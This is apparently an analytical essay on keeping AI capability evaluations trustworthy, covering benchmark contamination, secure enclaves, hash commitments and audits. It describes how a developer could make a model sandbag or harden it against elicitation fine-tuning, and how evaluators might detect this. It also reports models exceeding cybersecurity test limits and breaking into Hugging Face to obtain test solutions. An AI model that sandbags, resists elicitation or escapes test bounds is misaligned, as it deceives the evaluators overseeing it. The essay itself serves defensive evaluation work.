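In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched Olmo 3's public training data for duplicates of benchmark problems. They counted a text as a duplicate if learning to solve it would be enough to solve the test problem. They found duplicates of every problem in MBPP, a set of basic programming tasks, and of at least 76% of problems from the programming competition site CodeForces. No single standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

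They then trained Olmo 3 on new versions of half the problems in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Accuracy rose from 66% to about 86–88%, and rose just as much on the half the model had never seen in any form. Performance on a related benchmark stayed flat, but the model was already scoring near chance there, so this is weak evidence that the improvement was specific to MuSR. Training on texts merely about similar subjects made little difference.

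A more realistic test replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary training examples with duplicates. Across three models, scores on the unseen half were 10–11 points higher than with clean data, though part of the difference for Olmo 3 came from the clean version getting worse. The effect also varied by benchmark, and reworded duplicates barely helped on a set of logic puzzles.

Keeping tasks secret hides their exact wording but may not hide what type of tasks they are. An evaluator can therefore keep all 400 tasks secret and still get an inflated score if the developer has trained on tasks of the same type.

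### Which way does the error go?

In a dangerous-capability test, ordinary contamination makes a model look more capable than it is, so the error is on the cautious side. Preparing a model to resist elicitation is more dangerous because it makes the model look less capable than it is.

Suppose the model can really solve 80% of the evaluator's tasks, but solves only 20% when it sandbags. The effect of a leak depends on which set leaks and what the developer wants:

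| What leaks | Developer wants a high score | Developer wants a low score |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement set | Close to 100% | About 20% |
| Elicitation set | 80%, or somewhat higher | About 20% |

If the measurement set leaks, a developer that wants a high score can train the model on the solutions. This is ordinary contamination, which the methods above are designed to find.

If the elicitation set leaks, a developer that wants a high score can train the model on the demonstrations before handing it over. The evaluator was going to train on them anyway, so the final score may hardly change. But the score before elicitation will be higher, so the improvement will look smaller. A developer that used the leaked examples to create thousands of similar ones could also push the final score above 80%, much as Spiesberger and colleagues did with MuSR.

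If the measurement set leaks, a developer that wants a low score can train the model to fail on its 200 tasks and behave normally on all others. The model would then already do well on the elicitation set, so fine-tuning would have little to correct.

If the elicitation set leaks, a developer that wants a low score can let the model solve those 200 tasks and sandbag on everything else. Alternatively, it can make the model sandbag on the elicitation tasks too and harden it against training on them. Either approach would leave the final score near 20%.

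The evaluator can catch some of this by scoring the original model on both sets before any fine-tuning. Because the evaluator split the 400 tasks at random, the two scores should be similar. If the model solves about 20% of the tasks overall, chance alone should rarely make the scores differ by more than about 8 percentage points. A model that solves 80% of one set and 20% of the other is behaving differently on them. This check works against any developer that has changed how the model answers the tasks in only one set. It doesn't catch hardening, because a hardened model can score 20% on both.

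The danger is reversed when a high score is reassuring, as in a test of how reliably a model refuses harmful requests. Ordinary contamination could then hide a serious problem.

### Would the detectors notice hardening?

Overlap search is the easiest method to adapt. It shows whether the elicitation examples were in the training data, whatever the developer used them for. An honest developer could run it to rule out accidental inclusion, but a dishonest one could leave out the relevant files because it controls the records. Zarzecki and colleagues conclude that openness about training data is still the most reliable evidence against contamination, but an evaluator can't expect that openness from a dishonest developer.

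Verbatim completion and the statistical tests are less suitable, because they rely on leaked text being unusually easy for the model to predict. Hardening may instead make the leaked examples harder to predict. TAR, for example, trains a model so that its predictions stay as uncertain as possible after an attack. An evaluator could look for text that is unusually hard to predict, but a model that lacked knowledge of the subject might give the same result. The evaluator's 200 elicitation examples may also be too few, since Zarzecki and colleagues used at least 1,000 texts for the final step of their best detector.

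The idea behind twin tests is more promising. Suppose set A may have leaked, and the evaluator writes set B after the developer hands over the model. The evaluator fine-tunes one copy of the model on A and another on B, then scores both on the same measurement tasks. If the copy trained on A stays at 20% and the copy trained on B reaches 80%, the developer has probably prepared for A.

The evaluator would first need to know that the two sets are equally good for training. It could check this the way Zhang and colleagues checked GSM1k, by trying both on a model whose training data predates set A. If A and B improve that model equally, a large difference on the suspect model has few innocent explanations.

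This test would miss hardening that carries over to new examples. Rosati and colleagues' defence, for instance, held up against new examples from the same source. A model hardened in that way would score 20% after training on either set, just as Olmo 3 improved equally on both halves of MuSR. Writing set B in a different style or drawing it from a different source would make a gap more likely, but would make it harder to keep the two sets comparable.

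Nobody appears to have published this experiment on a model that keeps a hidden ability. The contamination studies tested models trained to do well on a benchmark, and the hardening studies mostly tried to remove an ability for everyone. Tamirisa and colleagues came close by comparing a model hardened against a particular attack with one that wasn't, but an evaluator has only one model and would have to vary the data instead. A red team could harden a password-locked model against set A, then fine-tune it on A and on B to test whether a gap between the results reveals the hardening.

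## How can private data be protected, and what does secrecy cost?

The outside evaluator with 400 private tasks can protect them in several ways, but each requires trusting the developer, a chip manufacturer or the evaluator itself. Keeping the tasks secret also prevents other people from finding mistakes in them.

### Keeping the test in the evaluator's hands

The most direct protection is for the evaluator to obtain the model's weights and run everything on its own computers, so that the developer never receives either set of tasks. Anyone can do this with an open-weight model. Developers of proprietary models rarely agree to it, because the weights are very expensive to produce and could be dangerous if stolen. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) write that they know of no outside evaluator that has received a frontier model's weights in order to keep a benchmark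 private.

This arrangement assumes that the evaluator can guard the weights and contain the model, which is difficult even for specialists. OpenAI reports that in July 2026, models went beyond the intended limits of cybersecurity tests at two outside evaluators, one of which was the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). On 1 October, UK AISI published an update on the security changes it had made to its evaluations and the work that remained.

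The tasks also need protection between tests. If the evaluator encrypts the files and stores the key elsewhere, a thief who copies the files can't read them. The models that broke into Hugging Face to get test solutions would have needed the key as well. But ordinary encryption stops helping when the test begins, because the model has to read the tasks.

### Relying on a contract

If the developer keeps the weights, the evaluator has to send its tasks to the developer's servers, and a contract governs how the developer handles them. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes this as Google's long-standing practice. Google combined contracts with zero-logging, under which the servers keep no record of the prompts.

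For capability elicitation, the contract should cover the training file and the fine-tuned model as well as the prompts and answers. It should bar the developer from training on this material and specify when the developer must delete it.

A contract protects private test data only if the developer keeps its word and avoids mistakes. Trask and colleagues warn that the data could still end up in a later training run by accident, even with zero-logging in place. The evaluator would probably never find out, which also makes deliberate breaches hard to deter. If a false low score is worth $100 million to a developer and the chance of being caught is 5%, the penalty must exceed $2 billion for cheating to lose money on average.

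### Computing on data that neither side can see

A *secure enclave* is a protected area of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner can't read. It could let an evaluator test a proprietary model without either side revealing its secrets to the other.

The protection starts with secret numbers that the manufacturer builds into each chip. When an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. The chip also produces an *attestation*, a signed list of the software running inside the enclave. The list identifies each piece by its *hash*, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software. The manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone check that the signature came from a genuine chip.

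Trask and colleagues describe how two parties can use this for a test:

1. One party rents the machine and starts the enclave. This gives it the power to switch the enclave off, but no other privilege.
2. Each party requests an attestation and compares the hashes with those of software it trusts. If the source code is public, it can rebuild the software and calculate the hashes itself.
3. The developer uploads its encrypted weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator uploads its encrypted tasks and scoring code.
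4. Each party reviews the other's code. Either can black out secret lines, as long as an automatic check confirms that those lines use only approved functions that can't send data out.
5. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the test and releases the result to whoever they agreed should receive it.

The scheme assumes that the chip manufacturer and the company that owns the machine won't collude, and that the hardware has no exploitable flaws. Researchers have found several such flaws, including *side channels*, which let an attacker infer secrets from clues such as how long a computation takes.

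### Three pilots

The first pilot, in 2024, involved the non-profit OpenMined, UK AISI and Anthropic. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that it used the old public model GPT-2 and five rows from a public biology dataset in place of real secrets. Preparing, approving and running the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on the same call. Transferring the files, running the computation and returning the results took only 71 seconds of that.

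Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, measured what an enclave costs to run. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. Their enclave ran on an ordinary processor, so they had to compress the model. They compared this setup with the same processor without an enclave and with an uncompressed model on a GPU, the type of chip that normally runs AI models.

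| Setup | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor with enclave | $5.80 | 1.84 | 51.4% |
| Processor without enclave | $2.61 | 2.04 | 52.6% |
| GPU without enclave | $0.12 | 202 | 58.9% |

The enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 matches the gap between the GPU and the processor without an enclave. For a small test, the delay matters more than the money. Two hundred answers of 1,000 tokens each would cost less than $12 but take about 30 hours. Most of the slowdown comes from using an ordinary processor, and newer GPUs have enclaves. Trask and colleagues report a computing overhead below 5% for the GPU enclave they used.

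That work was the first test of this kind in which both sides had real secrets to protect. In 2026, Google DeepMind supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a proprietary model. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested it on prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the consortium MLCommons. The prompts came from a reserve that no model had processed. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own private prompts. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators couldn't see the weights, and Google DeepMind couldn't see the prompts or the model's responses.

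Trask and colleagues acknowledge gaps in the setup. AVERI couldn't inspect all of the code that ran Gemini because some of it was proprietary, though AVERI knew this and accepted the arrangement. Outsiders couldn't reproduce the operating system builds, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation.

These gaps matter little if the worry is accidental contamination, but more if the developer might want the data, because Google was the developer, owned the machine and was part of the checking process. An evaluator could insist on using another company's machine, as in the 2024 pilot, which ran on Microsoft's cloud, but the developer would then have to trust its weights to that company's enclave.

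Most of the funding has gone to people and software. Longterm Wiki's *OpenMined Foundation — Secure Enclaves for LLM Evaluation* records a grant of $10,943,400 over two years from Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work. Trask and colleagues say legal agreements and code review are now a bigger obstacle than computing power.

### Could an evaluator fine-tune inside an enclave?

All three pilots only queried a finished model. Fine-tuning inside an enclave would solve the problem with APIs by keeping the training file hidden from the developer. The enclave would also have to destroy the fine-tuned weights afterwards, since comparing them with the original weights can reveal what the evaluator trained on.

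The main difficulty is model size. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite ran on a single GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would need 13 such GPUs just to hold it, and training takes much more memory than answering questions. Trask and colleagues plan to extend their method to clusters of GPUs. According to the report on the 2024 pilot, clusters bring new side channels, because the timing of messages between GPUs could reveal details of the model.

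An enclave also helps an evaluator that distrusts the developer. In Schnabl and colleagues' design, the attestation includes a hash of the model's weights, so the developer can't test one model and release another under the same name. Users can later check that the model answering them is the one that got the published score.

### Sealing the data before the test

Hashes can also show that an evaluator didn't change its tasks after seeing the results. In a *hash commitment*, the evaluator adds a long random number to its file of tasks, calculates the hash of the combined file, and publishes only the hash. Later it reveals the file and the random number, and anyone can recalculate the hash and check that it matches. With a modern hash function, finding a second file with the same hash is practically impossible.

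The random number is essential when the secret has few possible values. In the ten-kinds example, there are only 120 ways to draw three kinds of data. If the evaluator published a hash of its draw without the random number, the developer could hash all 120 possibilities and see which one matched.

A commitment can also prove that the draw was random, which an evaluator that tests only a few models a year can't show from its record:

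1. Before the handover, the evaluator chooses a long secret number and publishes its hash.
2. The developer hands over the model.
3. Both wait for a public random number that neither controls, such as the result of a national lottery.
4. The evaluator hashes the secret number and the public number together, and uses the result to pick one of the 120 combinations.
5. After scoring, the evaluator reveals its secret number, and anyone can repeat the calculation.

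The evaluator can't steer this draw because it fixed its number first, and the developer can't predict it without knowing the secret number.

Commitments don't prevent all cheating. An evaluator could commit to several different datasets and later reveal only the one that gave a convenient result. A complete public record makes this harder. In Schnabl and colleagues' system, the enclave sends a signed entry to a public log, linking the score to the hashes of the model, the test code and the dataset. But a hash can't show that the tasks were good or that nobody leaked them.

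### Fresh data for each round

Writing new tasks protects an evaluation from any earlier leak. Truong, Wang and colleagues argue in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* that hiding data isn't enough and that evaluators must keep replacing it or limit how often models see it. Their example is SEAL, a set of private leaderboards run by the data company Scale AI. SEAL blocks models that may already have seen its prompts through an API.

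Replacing all the data takes a lot of work. If an expert needs five hours to write and check a task, 400 new tasks take 2,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work. The elicitation set takes less work to replace if a handful of demonstrations is enough, but the measurement set has to stay large.

New measurement tasks also make it harder to compare models. Suppose two models each solve about half the tasks. If they take different sets of 200, chance can separate their scores by up to 9.8 percentage points at the 95% level. If they take the same 200, and exactly one model succeeds on a fifth of them, that margin falls to 6.2 points. An evaluator could keep some old tasks in each new set to link the rounds, but those tasks are the most likely to have leaked.

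Evaluators can also release part of a dataset and hold back the rest. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's industry ministry (ISED), recommends using the hidden part as a control, since a model that does much better on the public part has probably trained on it. The post warns that developers can use released tasks to generate similar ones for training, so evaluators would need to withhold a large proportion. Evaluators haven't agreed on how much.

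### What the rules ask for

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, contains the most specific requirements. It is voluntary, and its drafters assumed it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. It asks these companies to bring in qualified outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already judged safe, or they can't find any after a proper search. The evaluators must have information security procedures and agree to protect commercial secrets.

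In return, developers should give evaluators adequate access. Depending on the test, this can include the model's internal activity, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. The chapter suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Elicitation should match what relevant malicious users could achieve and minimise the risk of sandbagging.

The chapter bars developers from storing or analysing inputs and outputs from outside evaluators' test runs "without express permission". A measurement set needs this protection, but it's less clear that the rule covers an elicitation set, because a file of training examples isn't obviously an input to a test run. An evaluator that fine-tunes through an API should define that permission in its contract.

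American guidance is also voluntary and deals more with the quality of tests than with secrecy. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at NIST, the US standards institute, is meant to make evaluations valid, transparent and reproducible. NIST accepted comments on it until 31 March 2026. In the same month, CAISI agreed to work with OpenMined on evaluations in which the data, model or benchmark must stay confidential (NIST, *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*, 2026).

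NIST has since begun running its own tests of models on unseen data in an isolated environment, according to *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment* (Bordoloi, 2026). The programme started with image analysis rather than dangerous capabilities.

In the UK, access to models depends on the developer's consent. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* calls the institute's work with Anthropic and OpenAI "voluntary". *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined in September 2026 to let the institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. An evaluator that depends on developers' goodwill is in a weak position to insist on strict secrecy.

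The institute's handling of its July incident gives some idea of how it discloses problems. It told OpenAI on 3 August that the company's model had gone beyond the test's limits, and it published its own account.

The UK and Canadian institutes belong to an international network that has begun to write shared guidance. NAAIMES (2026), its best-practice document for automated evaluations, does not cover how evaluators should build their own tests. The Canadian post, written for the same network, sorts audiences into the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and developers. It suggests that developers may need detailed findings, including vulnerabilities, to improve their models. Sharing these details makes sense when an honest developer has a flawed model, but a developer that wants a low score could use them to prepare its next model.

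### Mistakes that outsiders can't see

On 12 June 2026, Epoch AI released a corrected version of FrontierMath, the collection of hard maths problems that OpenAI had paid for. Epoch AI had found errors in 42% of the original problems, and it corrected 135 problems and removed another 12. The first public notice of the errors had come a month earlier, when Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. By then the public had known about the benchmark for 18 months without having access to its problems.

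The errors had made models look weaker than they were. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose across the board on the new version, while the ranking of models stayed similar. Claude Fable 5 led with 87% on the main set. If every error had made its problem impossible to answer correctly, a model that skilled would have scored only about 50% on the original version.

An error of this kind is dangerous in a test of dangerous abilities because it can make a model look less capable than it is. Suppose that 30% of the evaluator's test tasks are impossible because of mistakes. A model that can solve 80% of sound tasks would then score 56% after successful elicitation. If the developer had to add safeguards at 60%, this score would not trigger them, even though the model had not sandbagged.

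OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro shows that outsiders can find broken tasks when they can see them. An automated filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public programming tasks, and OpenAI then reviewed these in two ways. In the first review, AI agents ran the tests and inspected the code, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five experienced engineers reviewed each flagged task, and this review identified 249 as broken, or 34.1%. From these two results, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

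Some of these faults made correct solutions fail, as in SWE-bench Verified, and others let incomplete solutions pass. The engineers identified the second kind as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the agents' review did so in 4.1%. Even a careful audit can therefore leave doubt about whether the scores are too high or too low.

OpenAI could audit SWE-Bench Pro without seeing anyone's private files. With FrontierMath, the only party outside Epoch with access to most of the problems was the company that had funded them. The two cases don't show that secrecy causes errors, since the public benchmark had serious flaws too.

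An evaluator can audit its own hidden tasks, but every additional reviewer is another person who could leak them. Assigning five reviewers to each of 286 tasks requires 1,430 reviews. AI reviewers are cheaper, but sending the tasks to a commercial model gives them to its developer. The evaluator would do better to run an open-weight model on its own computers.

The evaluator could also let an independent auditor check a sample. It would seal each of its 400 tasks with a separate hash before the test, and the auditor would choose 20 at random to open afterwards. If 42% of the tasks had errors that a careful reader could spot, the chance of the sample containing none would be less than 1 in 50,000. If only 5% had errors, the auditor would miss them all about 35% of the time. A sample this size would therefore very likely expose a badly flawed test, but a clean sample wouldn't prove that a test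 was nearly free of errors.

### The case for openness and the case for secrecy

Stanford publishes nearly all the prompts, model outputs and scoring code for HELM, its collection of language-model tests, so anyone can repeat or dispute a result. Truong and colleagues describe the wider argument for openness, which is that any hidden part of a test may conceal bias and favours people with privileged access. On this view, evaluators should deal with contamination by continually adding new tasks. The Canadian post also makes openness the default, but it exempts hazardous material, methods for attacking models, and test sets that might end up in training data.

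Scale AI publishes the general methods behind its SEAL leaderboards but keeps the datasets private, so researchers can't check individual answers or study why a model failed. They also have to trust Scale AI, which sells training data to the companies whose models it ranks. If that training data resembles the test data, those customers could gain an unfair advantage without anyone intending it.

Economic theory gives some support to partial secrecy. Truong and colleagues cite work by Ederer, Holden and Meyer on an employer that rewards a worker on several measures and announces that it will choose at random between two sets of weights for them. A worker who dislikes risk then spreads effort across all the measures. This can beat the best fully open scheme if the worker knows more than the employer about which measures are easiest to improve. An evaluator uses much the same idea when it publishes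 the probabilities of a random choice but keeps the result secret.

Truong and colleagues want evaluators to publish what a test is meant to measure and the evidence that it does so, while hiding the questions and answers. Their model is the SAT, the American college admissions exam, whose publisher keeps questions still in use secret but releases detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. They would also hide the scoring rules. This goes too far for a dangerous-capability test, because a developer that has to delay a release, or a public that has to live with one, needs to know how the evaluator reached its decision.

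Most of an elicitation plan can be public if the evaluator separates the plan from the choices it makes at random:

| Part of the test | Who can see it, and when |
|---|---|
| Purpose, scoring rules and conflicts of interest | Everyone, before the test |
| Kinds of data and the odds of choosing each | Everyone, before the test |
| Range of training methods and settings | Everyone, before the test |
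| Kinds and settings actually drawn | Everyone, after the developer commits to a version for release |
| Sample of tasks and transcripts | Independent auditors, after scoring |
| Tasks the evaluator will use again | Nobody outside the evaluator, apart from any sample an auditor opens |
| Hazardous tasks | Vetted experts only, even after the evaluator retires them |

This follows Kerckhoffs's principle, except that the exact settings are worth hiding until the developer can no longer prepare for them, because hardening can fail against an unfamiliar protocol. Announcing a range of settings and drawing from it after the handover keeps that advantage and still lets outsiders criticise the method.

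Publishing the plan also makes up for some of the lost reproducibility. A second institute can't rerun a test on tasks it has never seen, but it can follow the same specification, write 200 tasks of its own and test the same model. If the two institutes get similar scores, it is less likely that a leak or faulty tasks at one of them distorted its score. A large difference would give both institutes reason to open their tasks to an auditor.
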